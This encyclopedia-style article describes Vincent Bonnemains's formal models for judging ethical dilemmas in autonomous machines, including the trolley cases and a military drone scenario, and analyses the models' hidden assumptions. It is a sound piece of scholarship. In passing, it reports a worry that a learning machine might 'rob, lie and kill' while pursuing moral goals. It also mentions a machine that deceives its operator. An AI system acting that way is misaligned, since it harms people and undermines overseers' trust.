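# Vincent Bonnemains and his formal models of ethical dilemmas for autonomous machines

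## Career, doctoral project and the case for ethical reasoning in machines

Vincent Bonnemains is a French computer scientist who has worked on machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. In two papers and a doctoral thesis from 2016 to 2019, he and his supervisors, Catherine Tessier and Claire Saurel, translated three ethical theories into logical notation. They wanted a program that could apply each theory to the same dilemma and explain the result to a person. He did this work at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, in Toulouse, where the machine they most often considered was a drone controlled jointly by software and a human operator.

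### Career and publications

*How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, a 2016 workshop paper by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, presented the first version of the model. Bonnemains listed his affiliations as ONERA and University Paul Sabatier, in Toulouse. The three revised and extended the model in *Embedded ethics* (2018), an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. In that article, all three listed only ONERA as their affiliation and thanked the Occitanie regional authority for contributing to the PhD grant.

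The thesis is titled "Formal ethical reasoning and dilemma identification in a human-artificial agent system". According to ISAE-SUPAERO (2019), the Toulouse aerospace engineering school, Bonnemains defended it on 11 December 2019, supervised by Tessier and Saurel. He belonged to the doctoral school EDSYS and to a joint ISAE-ONERA research team.

A bibliographic database lists four works by Vincent Bonnemains between 2016 and 2024: the two papers, the thesis, and a journal article published well after the defence. In that article, *Making Moral Decisions With Artificial Agents As Advisors*, Fabre, Mouratille and colleagues (2024) measured people's brain activity while they made moral decisions with and without a machine's advice. Bonnemains is the third of its five authors. The database gives four as a minimum, and at least one work is missing, a French white paper that he co-wrote with twelve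 others (Balbo, Berreby and colleagues, *Éthique et agents autonomes*). ISAE-SUPAERO's entry for the thesis gives no start date, jury or awarding institution, and the record of the 2024 article lists no employer for him.

CCNE, the French national ethics committee, describes Tessier as a senior researcher at ONERA who works on modelling ethical reasoning and on the ethics of "autonomous" robots. She is also ONERA's research integrity and ethics officer, sits on the ethics committee of the French ministry of defence, and belonged to the expert group that prepared UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence. A 2017 congress programme from the doctoral school EDSYS lists her as its director. In 1993 Saurel published a paper on preferences in automated reasoning with Claudette Cayrol and Véronique Royer, and the model's rules for comparing groups of consequences draw on that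 paper.

### ETHICAA and the sharing of authority

The thesis developed alongside a larger project, ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), funded by the French National Research Agency (ANR). An "agent" here is software or a robot that acts on someone's behalf. ANR's project page, *Ethics and Autonomous Agents*, lists a grant of 993,788 euros and a duration of 48 months from January 2014. ETHICAA's own page, *French National Research Agency Funding*, lists 55 months. Either way, the project ended more than a year before Bonnemains defended his thesis. He and his co-authors thanked the ETHICAA team for discussions and advice, and ONERA for resources.

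Grégory Bonnet of GREYC, a computer science laboratory in Caen, coordinated six partners: GREYC, ONERA, the Paris computer science laboratory LIP6, the Institut Mines-Télécom, the Institut Henri Fayol at the Ecole des Mines in Saint-Etienne, and the company Ardans. Their stated objective was to define what an autonomous entity would have to be to manage ethical conflicts. They had four kinds of conflict in mind: within a single agent, between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and its human operator or user, and among several agents, some of whom may be people. An early paper by the ETHICAA team, *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, collected practical case studies of such conflicts and identified their main features.

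Two of the ETHICAA project's choices matter for what Bonnemains built. The partners separated morality from ethics. Following the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, they took morality to be a set of binding rules for judging actions against fixed values, and ethics to be an optional evaluation that depends more on the situation. They also preferred symbolic reasoning, in which a program works through explicit statements step by step, to machine learning, because they wanted to give an operator or user reasons along with decisions.

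The partners chose two fields in which to test these ideas. In one, software agents would manage the privacy settings of people's accounts on a social network. In the other, an artificial agent and a human operator would fly a drone together. The drone case was close to ONERA's interest in authority sharing, in which a human operator and a machine can each make decisions in the same mission. Tessier had written on the subject with Frédéric Dehais in 2012, and Bonnemains and colleagues presented the 2016 model as part of a plan to design an "authority-sharing manager" between a robot and a human.

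Ethical questions arise in such a system because the operator and the machine may favour different decisions, and someone then has to weigh the arguments on each side. In 2018, Bonnemains and colleagues proposed that the machine could present the operator with possible decisions and arguments for and against each one, including arguments from ethical theories that the operator might not have considered. In that role, the machine need not make the final decision.

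ONERA's *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, a proposal for a doctoral project to follow Bonnemains's, assigns responsibility for the choice to the algorithm's designer when the robot is fully autonomous, and to the operator when the robot and operator share authority. It is hard for an operator to take that responsibility with only a recommendation to go on, which is one practical reason for wanting a program that can explain its recommendations.

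### Dilemmas and the three ethical frameworks

These papers use "ethical dilemma" to mean a situation in which every possible decision overrides at least one of the decision-maker's moral principles. The usual example is a case that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A trolley that can no longer stop is heading for five people working on the track. Someone standing at a switch can either let the five die or divert the trolley onto another track, killing one person. Bonnemains and colleagues count doing nothing as a decision, so the person at the switch cannot avoid the dilemma by abstaining.

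The definition fits a human better than a robot, whose "principles" are whatever its designers gave it. ONERA therefore considers a robot to be in a moral dilemma when each possible decision goes against at least one moral value of a human who would have to decide in its place.

The model uses three ethical frameworks, which are theories for judging decisions. In utilitarian ethics only consequences matter, so the best decision is the one that does the most good or the least harm, whatever the means. In the switch dilemma, moving the switch is acceptable and doing nothing is not, because five lives outweigh one.

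Deontological ethics evaluates a decision by its nature, regardless of its results. The clearest example is the footbridge dilemma, a variant of the trolley case with no switch, in which the only way to save five people is to push one man off a bridge onto the track. Bonnemains and colleagues classify pushing a man to his death as a bad act, which makes it unacceptable under this framework however many people it would save. By a utilitarian count, the footbridge and switch cases are equivalent, because the same number of people live and die in each.

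The third framework, the Doctrine of Double Effect, applies to acts that have both good and harmful results. It allows the harm if the act is not itself bad, if the harm is neither the goal nor the means of reaching it, and if the harm is proportionate to the good. Moving the switch passes because the death on the second track does nothing to rescue the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. Pushing the man fails, since his body stops the trolley and his death is the means of the rescue. Bonnemains and colleagues included the doctrine partly because it can distinguish between decisions that the other two frameworks judge equally, and partly because it has a place in the laws of war.

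Philosophers usually count virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, among the major theories, but Bonnemains and his co-authors left it out. In 2016 they doubted that an artificial agent could be called honest or brave at all. By 2018 they gave a different reason. A single generous act does not make anyone generous, so judging virtue requires a history of conduct, and their model covers only one decision in one situation.

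### Why a machine might need to reason about ethics

Bonnemains and colleagues begin their case for ethical reasoning in machines by distinguishing autonomous machines from automated ones. They use a definition from the US Defense Science Board, in which an automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation, while an autonomous one composes and selects its own courses of action based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. Some autonomous machines will work in settings where a human would have to take ethical considerations into account when making choices.

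The authors give three examples. A search and rescue robot arriving after an earthquake has to reach some victims before others. An autonomous car that can no longer avoid an accident has to hit something or someone. A home-care robot has to balance its user's privacy against the user's need for nursing. In each case, every choice leaves something to regret. The authors conclude that certain machines, in certain contexts, need some kind of ethical reasoning. Because the machines in their examples cannot avoid ethical situations, the authors set aside what the philosopher James Moor called implicit ethical machines, which are designed so that such situations never arise.

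The home-care robot is probably the most telling of the three cases, because the conflict between privacy and care could arise on any ordinary day. But the examples show only that the behaviour of these machines will have moral consequences. A designer could accept that and still prefer to set fixed rules in advance, such as an order of priority for victims, rather than build ethical reasoning into the machine. The case for explicit reasoning therefore depends on what is wrong with fixed rules.

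Bonnemains and colleagues mainly object that rules conflict, which leaves a machine that has only rules with no way to decide. They discuss two proposed solutions, both from members of ETHICAA. Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon proposed ranking rules by context. For example, a car on a motorway must drive at 80 km/h or more, but on black ice it must not exceed 30 km/h, and a higher-order rule can determine which limit applies. Bonnemains and colleagues grant that this works for conflicting norms, but object that it presumes a norm for every situation and that ranking norms cannot solve a dilemma. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had used a logic that tolerates exceptions to handle the conflict between "do not lie" and "do not let someone be harmed", but this approach requires someone to write down every exception beforehand.

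The objection about exceptions is the stronger of the two. A ranking of norms can always produce a decision in a dilemma, but the overridden principle still holds, as it would under any other method. The model by Bonnemains and his co-authors also relies on rankings, including one that places human lives above goods. It differs from the rule-based systems mainly in that it keeps several ethical theories side by side and reports where they disagree.

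If people cannot write the rules, a machine might learn them. The first worry is that a system that learns ethics from people may also learn their misconduct, which its builders hoped to avoid. Christopher Santos-Lang had argued in 2002 that machines should learn ethics on their own, since people never finish learning it themselves. Bonnemains and colleagues object, as Santos-Lang had also noticed, that a learning machine may depart from its goal for a while in order to pursue it better later, so it could "rob, lie and kill" on its way to becoming a moral paragon. Santos-Lang proposed limiting the machine's power while it is immature, as parents do with children.

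Bonnemains and his co-authors also criticise GenEth, a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that derives general principles from examples, because they think generalising is poorly suited to ethics, where so much depends on context. Examples might well yield "do not harm", but it is hard to see which examples would yield the right law for the footbridge dilemma. The methods they discuss, genetic algorithms and inductive logic programming, were already old in 2018. Their argument about generalising depends more on these methods than does their argument about bad teachers, which applies to any system that learns from human conduct.

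Another reason not to copy human behaviour is that people may hold robots to different norms. In a 2015 experiment with a variant of the trolley case, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people judged the same conduct differently depending on whether the actor was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot. A robot that faithfully copied humans might therefore not behave as people expect a robot to. Bonnemains and his co-authors aimed only for reasoning that a human observer could *consider* ethical.

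Bonnemains and colleagues also question the claim, made by some writers about military robots, that an autonomous machine could be "more ethical" than a human being. They argue that calling one agent more ethical than another assumes that all ethical considerations fit on a single scale, which they hardly ever do in real situations. For example, a machine that spares more lives but deceives its operator is better in one respect and worse in another. This objection applies to the general claim but not to a narrower one, such as that a robot would break a particular law of war less often than soldiers do, which can be settled by counting violations. Without a common scale, a single overall ethical score would hide the conflict in a dilemma, so they had their program return a separate judgement from each ethical framework.

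## How the model judges a decision

All three frameworks use the same description of a dilemma, which sets out the situation before the decision and the situation that would follow each option. Each framework then applies its own rule to that description.

### From a decision to a new state of the world

The smallest unit of the model is the fact, a component of the world with two opposed values. In the switch dilemma, f₅ means that the five people on the main track are alive, and f̊₅ means that they are dead. A second fact, f₁ or f̊₁, describes the person on the side track in the same way. A world state is a list of facts. The switch dilemma begins in the state i = [f₅, f₁], with all six people alive.

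Bonnemains and colleagues distinguish decisions from events. A decision is the agent's choice to act, or to do nothing and let the world evolve. An event is anything that changes the facts, and it can come from the agent's decision, another agent or natural causes. Most earlier models were based on actions, which made it hard to represent an agent that decides not to intervene or lets someone else act.

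Two functions connect the steps. Event gives the event that follows from a decision, and Consequence gives the world state that the event produces:

Event(move the switch) = trolley hits one person

Consequence(trolley hits one person, i) = [f₅, f̊₁]

The model applies the same two functions to doing nothing. The trolley hits five people, and the new state is [f̊₅, f₁]. Inaction therefore has its own event and victims, like any other decision.

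This chain depends on strong assumptions. The agent knows every decision open to it and every effect of each one, so the model contains no probabilities. Decisions are "good" or "bad", and facts "positive" or "negative", from the agent's point of view. All human lives are equal, a simplification that avoids comparing their value. The agent also already knows that it is facing a dilemma.

Each framework has a function called Judgement, which takes a decision and an initial state and returns one of three values. A decision is acceptable (⊤) if it violates none of the framework's principles, unacceptable (⊥) if it violates some of them, and undetermined (?) if there is no way to tell. Because the function receives only one decision, it cannot represent virtue ethics. In 2018 Bonnemains and his coauthors allowed that people might come to see a machine with a system of moral values as virtuous,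 but left that question for later work.

### The three rules

Bonnemains and his co-authors present their rules as their own interpretations, because philosophers do not agree on a single reading of any of these theories. In the ETHICAA white paper, Balbo and colleagues add that an "ethical framework" coded in a machine means far less than the term does in philosophy, and that coding one never makes the machine itself ethical.

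The utilitarian rule starts by sorting the facts in each resulting state into positive and negative ones. It then uses a preference relation, in which a >ᵤ b means that fact a is preferable to fact b. This relation is a strict order: no fact is preferable to itself, two facts cannot each be preferable to the other, and preferences carry along a chain. A second relation, ≻ᵤ, does the same for sets of facts. If decisions d₁ and d₂ lead to states s₁ and s₂, then d₁ is better when both of these hold:

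Positive(s₁) ≻ᵤ Positive(s₂)

Negative(s₁) ≻ᵤ Negative(s₂)

The first line requires the greater good and the second the lesser evil, so "preferable" in the second line means less bad. If one decision is preferable on both criteria, it is acceptable and the other is unacceptable. If neither is, both are undetermined. With more than two options, a decision is acceptable only if it is better than all the others, and it is unacceptable if any other decision is better, even if no decision is better than all the rest.

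Utilitarians usually subtract harms from benefits and compare the totals, so they would prefer a decision that did far more good and slightly more harm than the alternative. In this model the result would be undetermined, because the relations only rank facts and provide no totals to subtract. Bonnemains and his co-authors chose rankings because some dilemmas involve unlike things, such as human lives and strategic goods, and they thought a purely numerical comparison unsuitable for those.

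The deontological rule uses a function that labels each decision good, neutral or bad. Good and neutral decisions are acceptable and bad ones are unacceptable, whatever the initial state or the consequences. The 2016 version had a fourth label for cases with too little information, which led to an undetermined judgement. The 2018 version drops that label, so the framework must always give a definite answer, although Bonnemains and his co-authors still say that the nature of some decisions may be impossible to judge.

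Under the Doctrine of Double Effect, a decision d that leads to state s is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

- **Deontological rule:** d is good or neutral.
- **Collateral damage rule:** no negative fact in s is a means to a positive fact in s.
- **Proportionality rule:** Negative(s) ⊑ₚ Positive(s), meaning that the harms are proportional to the benefits.

The collateral damage rule needs a way to express causes, because Consequence lists the facts that hold after an event without showing which fact caused which. The notation p ⊢ Fq means that the occurrence of p brings about q, sooner or later, in every possible future. The F stands for "finally" and comes from temporal logic, which deals with statements about time. Bonnemains and his co-authors give the example that buying candy leads to possessing candy.

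The doctrine forbids harm both as an end and as a means, but the formal rule tests only whether harm is a means. The model does not represent intention, and Bonnemains and his co-authors assume that the agent never wants a negative fact to happen. That is reasonable for a machine that was not designed to do evil, but it means that two agents who make the same decision for different reasons always receive the same judgement.

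The proportionality rule uses a relation between single facts, written a ⊏ₚ b, which means that a is less important than b or close to it in importance. Every fact is proportional to itself. The relation need not hold in reverse. For example, it is proportional to strike an aggressor who is trying to kill you, but not to try to kill someone who has struck you.

Bonnemains and his co-authors also assume that proportionality is transitive, so that if an offence is proportional to a blow and a blow to a killing, the offence is proportional to the killing. This holds for "lower than" but not for "close to", because small differences add up. Suppose that losing any sum of money is close in importance to losing ten euros less. Repeating that step would make the loss of a million euros proportional to the loss of a hundred. To avoid this, they would have to give up either transitivity or the words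 "close to".

### Comparing sets of facts

A decision usually has several effects, so the model needs a rule that extends a comparison between single facts to a comparison between sets. The authors offer two such aggregation criteria. For a relation R and two sets F and G:

- **EachForOne:** F R G if every f in F has at least one g in G such that f R g.
- **OneForEach:** F R G if every g in G has at least one f in F such that f R g.

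In 2016 they called these criteria "democratic" and "elitist". For proportionality, F contains the harms and G the benefits. EachForOne requires every harm to be proportional to some benefit, while OneForEach requires every benefit to have some harm that is proportional to it.

Bonnemains and colleagues illustrate the difference with a boy called Sam who wants some candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished, but he considers only the guilt proportional to the candy. The theft fails EachForOne because no benefit is proportional to the punishment. It passes OneForEach because the guilt is proportional to the candy, which is the only benefit. If Sam buys the candy, he will have no money left, but the seller will add a free lollipop. Sam considers the lost money proportional to each treat, so buying passes both criteria. If he kills the seller, he will go to jail and never have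 candy again. Neither harm is proportional to one candy, so killing the seller fails both.

As a test of proportionality, OneForEach is very weak. Once Sam's guilt has been judged proportional to the candy, the theft would pass no matter how many other harms followed from it. EachForOne does not have this flaw, but it never adds harms together. For example, flipping a switch might kill six people to save five. If the modeller lists the six deaths as separate facts, each is proportional to saving five people, and the decision passes. If the modeller lists them as a single fact, "six people dead", it would presumably fail. Bonnemains and his co-authors do not settle on either criterion, and suggest that others, or a combination, could be used instead.

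The same criteria can also change the utilitarian judgement. In 2018, Bonnemains and colleagues added the fact "not becoming a murderer" to the footbridge dilemma. They supposed that the agent prefers this fact to five people being alive, and prefers five people being alive to the one man being alive. Pushing the man has one positive result, that five people are alive, while doing nothing has two, that the man is alive and that the agent is not a murderer. EachForOne favours the result of pushing because five lives outrank one. OneForEach, as defined, favours the results of doing nothing because not becoming a murderer outranks five lives.

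The published example ranks only the positive facts, but it can be extended to the harms. If the agent ranks these in the mirror order, with becoming a murderer the worst, then five deaths, then one, neither decision is better on both benefits and harms, whichever criterion applies. One extra fact has changed the utilitarian judgement on pushing from acceptable to undetermined.

### The switch and the footbridge

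Without that extra fact, each decision in the two trolley cases has one positive and one negative result, so the two criteria always agree.

In the switch dilemma, the utilitarian comparison is {f₅} ≻ᵤ {f₁} for the benefits and {f̊₁} ≻ᵤ {f̊₅} for the harms, so moving the switch is preferable on both counts. Bonnemains and his coauthors label both decisions neutral, which makes both acceptable under the deontological rule. Both also satisfy the collateral damage rule of the Doctrine of Double Effect, since nobody's death is a means to anyone's survival. They assume that one death is proportional to saving five people but that five deaths are not proportional to saving one. Moving the switch therefore meets all three of the doctrine's conditions, while doing nothing fails the proportionality condition.

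In the footbridge dilemma, the utilitarian judgements are the same as for the switch. Bonnemains and his co-authors label pushing the man bad and doing nothing neutral, which determines the deontological judgements. Neither option is acceptable under the Doctrine of Double Effect. Pushing respects proportionality but breaks the other two rules, because the act is bad and the man's death is the means of saving the five. Doing nothing is neutral and uses nobody's death as a means, but five deaths are out of proportion to one life.

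| Dilemma | Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect | Double-effect rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Move the switch | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | None |
| Switch | Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Proportionality |
| Footbridge | Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Deontological, collateral damage |
| Footbridge | Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Proportionality |

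All three frameworks accept moving the switch. Bonnemains and his co-authors define a dilemma as a situation in which every decision overrides some moral principle, yet their model identifies no principle that moving the switch overrides.

The model's rejection of both options on the footbridge is more surprising. People usually invoke the doctrine to explain why one may not push the man, which implies that one may stand by. The model rejects standing by because it treats inaction as a decision with its own harms and applies the proportionality rule to them. An operator who consulted only this framework would learn that both options are wrong and get no help in choosing between them. Pushing breaks two rules and doing nothing breaks only one, but this difference does not affect the judgement, which has no degrees.

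There are no published agreement figures for these four decisions, but they can be counted from the table. The utilitarian and deontological frameworks agree on one decision out of four, the utilitarian framework and the Doctrine of Double Effect on three, and the deontological framework and the doctrine on two. In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues charted the similarity between the frameworks over three dilemmas, the two trolley cases and one about a drone and a missile launcher. They found the utilitarian and deontological frameworks "quite different" and the doctrine close to both, which they attributed to its combining a deontological rule with a proportionality rule.

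The count fits their conclusion, but the doctrine comes out close to utilitarianism largely because of how it judges inaction. On the two active decisions, moving the switch and pushing the man, the doctrine agrees with the deontological framework both times and with the utilitarian one only once, so a model that judged only actions would make it look like a version of deontology. On the two decisions to do nothing, it agrees with the utilitarian framework both times and never with the deontological one.

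### What the model took from earlier work

Bonnemains and his co-authors credit two earlier models, both by members of ETHICAA. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia presented the first in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), which formalised the Doctrine of Double Effect and tested it on the trolley cases. They used logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and a solver works out what follows from them.

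Berreby and colleagues measured proportionality by the number of people involved. Bonnemains and colleagues thought this too narrow and replaced it with their own proportionality relation, which can also compare a life with an object. They also added a judgement on doing nothing. In Berreby's program, the agent had to choose between moving the switch and pushing the man, and only moving the switch was permissible.

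Berreby and colleagues' earlier model handles causation better. Its programmers describe the tracks, the positions of the people, and the preconditions and effects of each event, and the solver derives the causal chain. In the footbridge case, it derives that pushing the man leads to a crash that kills him and prevents the crash that would have killed the five. A rule against using one undesirable event to prevent another then forbids the push. Bonnemains and colleagues instead state directly that the man's death brings about the survival of the five. Berreby and colleagues had criticised a previous program because its programmers had to specify whether a killing was intentional, and a milder form of that criticism applies to causal links entered by hand.

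These links can also be debatable. The man's body stops the trolley, so the five would be just as safe if he survived the impact. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a later program, Juno, that tests for causes instead of taking them as given. In Juno, one thing causes another if both are true and making the first false would make the second false too. Depending on how the modeller connected the collision, the death and the rescue, the man's death might not count as a cause of the rescue under this test, and the push would then satisfy the collateral damage rule.

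The two models also differ on pushing. Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself, and that it is wrong on the footbridge because it uses the man's death. If Bonnemains and colleagues had labelled pushing neutral for the same reason, their deontological framework would have accepted it, because that framework depends only on the label. The Doctrine of Double Effect would still have rejected it under the collateral damage rule.

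Bonnemains and his co-authors drew on *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) for the way each framework judges a decision. The agent in that paper has beliefs, desires, moral rules and a set of ethical principles, and each principle returns true or false for a given action. Bonnemains and his colleagues added a third value, undetermined. They presented applying several frameworks to one dilemma as a departure from earlier work, although the earlier agent also applies several principles to each action. They also objected that the earlier model did not explain how to establish that an action is moral, or examine the action's effects on the world. They intended the facts, events and consequences in their own model to fill that gap.

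Cointe and colleagues' agent, unlike Bonnemains and colleagues' model, ranks its principles and uses the ranking to choose an action. In one example, an agent is hiding someone from a killer, who demands to know where the victim is. The agent can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Its top-ranked principle, the Doctrine of Double Effect, permits both telling the truth and refusing. The next principle, which rules out anything a moral rule forbids, permits only refusing, so the agent refuses. Bonnemains and colleagues mention voting systems, game theory and multi-criteria methods as possible ways to compare the frameworks' judgements, but do not develop any of them.

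## The drone dilemma and the model's hidden choices

Only lives are at stake in the trolley cases, so counting them is enough to rank the outcomes. Bonnemains and colleagues devised the drone dilemma themselves, and it requires weighing lives against military equipment and a factory, with no common unit for measuring all three.

### The scenario and its encoding

In a war, an allied drone sets out to destroy an automated missile launcher that, according to intelligence, will target an allied ammunition factory of high strategic value. While the drone is on its way, a missile flies towards a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher free to fire on the factory. Or it can go on to destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile hit the shed and harm the civilians.

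Bonnemains and colleagues describe the case with four facts: the humans are safe (h), the drone is undamaged (d), the drone has reached its goal of destroying the launcher (o), and the factory is undamaged (s). A ring over a letter again marks the opposite value. The initial state is i = [h, d, o̊, s], and the two decisions lead to these states:

Interpose itself: [h, d̊, o̊, s̊]

Pursue the goal: [h̊, d, o, s]

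Interposing has one positive fact, h, and three negative ones. Pursuing the goal has three positive facts and one negative one, h̊.

In this scheme, the two values of a fact should negate each other, but the factory's values are "undamaged" (s) and "threatened" (s̊), and a factory can be both. This one is both from the start, because the launcher is already targeting it.

To rank such different facts, the authors assign each one to a field, a category of similar things, and then rank the fields. Here h belongs to the human field, and d, o and s belong to the lower-ranked field of goods. Any positive human fact is then preferable to any positive fact about goods, and any negative fact about goods is less bad than any negative human fact. The authors liken this to a lexicographic preference, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are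 the same.

### What each framework concludes

The utilitarian judgement depends on whether the model uses the field ranking. Without the ranking, and with no information about the number of civilians or the value of the factory, neither decision can be shown to be better, so both are undetermined. With the ranking, h is preferable to each of d, o and s, which gives {h} ≻ᵤ {d, o, s}. Each harm of interposing is also less bad than harm to humans, which gives {d̊, o̊, s̊} ≻ᵤ {h̊}. Both comparisons hold under either aggregation criterion, so interposing is acceptable and pursuing the goal is not.

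For the deontological framework, Bonnemains and his co-authors simply assume that both decisions are good in this context. Both are therefore acceptable.

Interposing is unacceptable under the Doctrine of Double Effect. The act is good, and its three harms are all proportional to saving the humans, but the drone's destruction is the means of saving them (d̊ ⊢ Fh), which breaks the collateral damage rule.

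Pursuing the goal respects that rule, because harming the civilians does not help protect the drone or the factory, or destroy the launcher. Proportionality is less clear. The authors assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory undamaged, which satisfies EachForOne. OneForEach also requires the harm to be proportional to keeping the drone undamaged, and they assume that it is not.

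| Decision | Utilitarian, no field ranking | Utilitarian, field ranking | Deontological | Double effect, EachForOne | Double effect, OneForEach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpose itself | Undetermined | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Pursue the goal | Undetermined | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Oddly, the decision to pursue the goal fails under OneForEach because it has benefits beyond protecting the factory, each too small to justify the harm by itself. If protecting the factory were the only benefit, the decision would pass.

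### Changing one input at a time

The next results come from changing only one input in the published example and reapplying the same rules. They do not appear in the published papers.

| Changed input | Effect on the judgements |
|---|---|
| The drone's destruction is no longer a negative fact | Double effect accepts interposing |
| The drone's destruction is no longer the cause of the humans' safety | Double effect accepts interposing |
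| Pursuing the goal has the label "bad" | The deontological framework and double effect both reject pursuing the goal |
| Harm to humans is not proportional to protecting the factory | Double effect rejects both decisions under either criterion |
| The supply shed becomes a fifth fact | The utilitarian judgement is undetermined even with the field ranking |

An army that regards drones as expendable might well make the first change. The remaining harms of interposing are then the missed goal and the threat to the factory. Neither is a means of saving anyone, and both are proportional to the humans' safety, so interposing satisfies all three rules of the doctrine. The second change reflects the same doubt as in the case of the man on the footbridge, since the civilians would be just as safe if the drone survived the impact.

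The proportionality assumption is hard to reconcile with the field ranking. The assumption treats harm to humans as no more important than the factory, or close to it in importance, while the ranking places every fact about humans above every fact about goods. This is not a contradiction, because the two relations belong to different frameworks. But a designer who believed that people always come before goods would probably drop the assumption, and the drone would then have no acceptable decision under double effect.

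The omission of the supply shed is a different problem. Bonnemains and colleagues say they select only facts whose values depend on the agent's decision. The shed's destruction seems to qualify, since the missile destroys it only if the drone does not intervene, but it is not among the four facts.

Suppose a modeller adds the shed to the field of goods without ranking it against the other goods. Interposing now has two benefits, the humans' safety and an intact shed. EachForOne requires each of these to be preferable to some benefit of pursuing the goal, and the unranked shed is not. Under OneForEach, interposing fails on the harms instead, because the loss of the shed must be worse than at least one harm of interposing, and the model has no ranking that makes it worse. Interposing therefore loses its utilitarian approval because the model counts an additional benefit. Ranking the shed above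 the drone would restore the original judgement.

### Where the moral judgement enters

These changes affect only how the designer describes and classifies the situation, not what happens to the missile, the civilians or the launcher. This supports the objection that the moral judgements are made in choosing the inputs, and the model only derives their consequences. The deontological framework shows this most clearly, since its judgement depends only on the label.

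Philosophers have made a similar complaint about double effect itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, critics find the proportionality condition vague. They argue that once someone spells out the principles that make a particular kind of harm permissible, those principles alone justify the harm.

Bonnemains and his co-authors accept that their inputs are subjective, but argue that a formal approach makes it possible to identify the subjectivity and locate it more precisely. The changes above support this, because each new judgement traces back to one entry that a critic can dispute. But locating a choice does not justify it, and they say that they have not described how to establish the rankings. People would have to set some of these, and a machine might learn others. The notation also does little to reveal omissions, and nothing in the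 formulas indicates that the shed is missing.

In their own account of subjectivity, Bonnemains and his co-authors start with the facts. People select and calibrate a machine's sensors and decide how to interpret the data. They also collect data for a purpose and tend to focus on whatever supports it. Someone must then label each fact positive or negative, and the right label may change with circumstances, especially in a military setting.

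Labelling decisions is harder. The authors note that people would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945. They also ask whether it is bad for an agent to do nothing when it witnesses a lie. The drone dilemma has the same problem, since "destroying a launcher" and "leaving civilians in the path of a missile" describe the same decision but suggest different labels.

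Preferences depend on context too. In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues gave the example of someone who would rather hurt a foot than let a crystal glass hit the floor. The same person would not necessarily cut a finger to get back a ring. People can also disagree about proportionality. Setting traps is a proportional response to cockroaches in a house and dropping an atomic bomb on it is not, but people often disagree about ordinary matters such as whether a price is too high. The aggregation criterion determines whether the drone may pursue its goal under the doctrine of double effect, although it looks like a technical detail by comparison.

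### Magnitude and uncertainty

Bonnemains and his co-authors concede that the field ranking leaves out magnitude, so a slight injury to one civilian would outweigh the loss of every factory an army owns. The ranking also leaves out what the goods are for. Losing an ammunition factory might later lead to soldiers' deaths, but the utilitarian framework covers only the state that directly follows the event. The researchers grant that a perfect consequentialist would assess all the later consequences as well, and that no agent can do this.

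They also concede that real effects, unlike the model's, may be uncertain or unexpected. In their own scenario, the launcher is only "likely" to target the factory, and they remark that the civilians' lives might not really be in danger. The model covers the first doubt with the word "threatened" and leaves out the second. An operator could not use it to work out how probable the harm to civilians must be before the drone should give up its mission.

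A smaller difficulty is that the model does not distinguish a goal the drone has not yet reached from one it can never reach because it has interposed itself. Bonnemains and his co-authors suggest adding a third value, "compromised", for the second case, and expect their functions to handle it.

### Self-sacrifice and intention

Bonnemains and colleagues are dissatisfied with the judgement against interposing. They conclude that the Doctrine of Double Effect forbids self-sacrifice, but ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

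Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine forbids this. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade. Defenders say that he intends to shield the others and merely foresees his own death, which makes the act permissible. By the same reasoning, the drone could interpose itself. But the philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that person intended to harm him. Critics conclude that the soldier's sacrifice is also a means of saving the others, and that if it is permissible, double effect cannot explain why.

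In the model, the doctrine has the same implications that the critics say it has. The model could not have expressed the defenders' view, because it does not represent intention.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe a version of the doctrine that addresses both problems. Their logic can represent an agent's beliefs and intentions, and their version permits bad effects as a means if the agent knows that they fall only on itself. It is uncertain whether this would permit the drone to interpose, since losing the drone also harms its owners and leaves the factory exposed. Their version also requires an action's net utility to exceed a set amount, so to adopt it, Bonnemains and his co-authors would need the common numerical scale that they introduced fields to avoid.

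The model also applies double effect to each decision separately, without comparing it with the alternatives. It can therefore approve pursuing the goal even though the drone could have saved the civilians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible versions of double effect require agents to minimise the harm they cause as a side effect. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that such agents must accept additional risk or give up some benefit to do so. His condition would weigh against pursuing the goal, at least if letting the missile through counts as causing the harm, as the model's treatment of inaction suggests.

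### Dilemmas as tests

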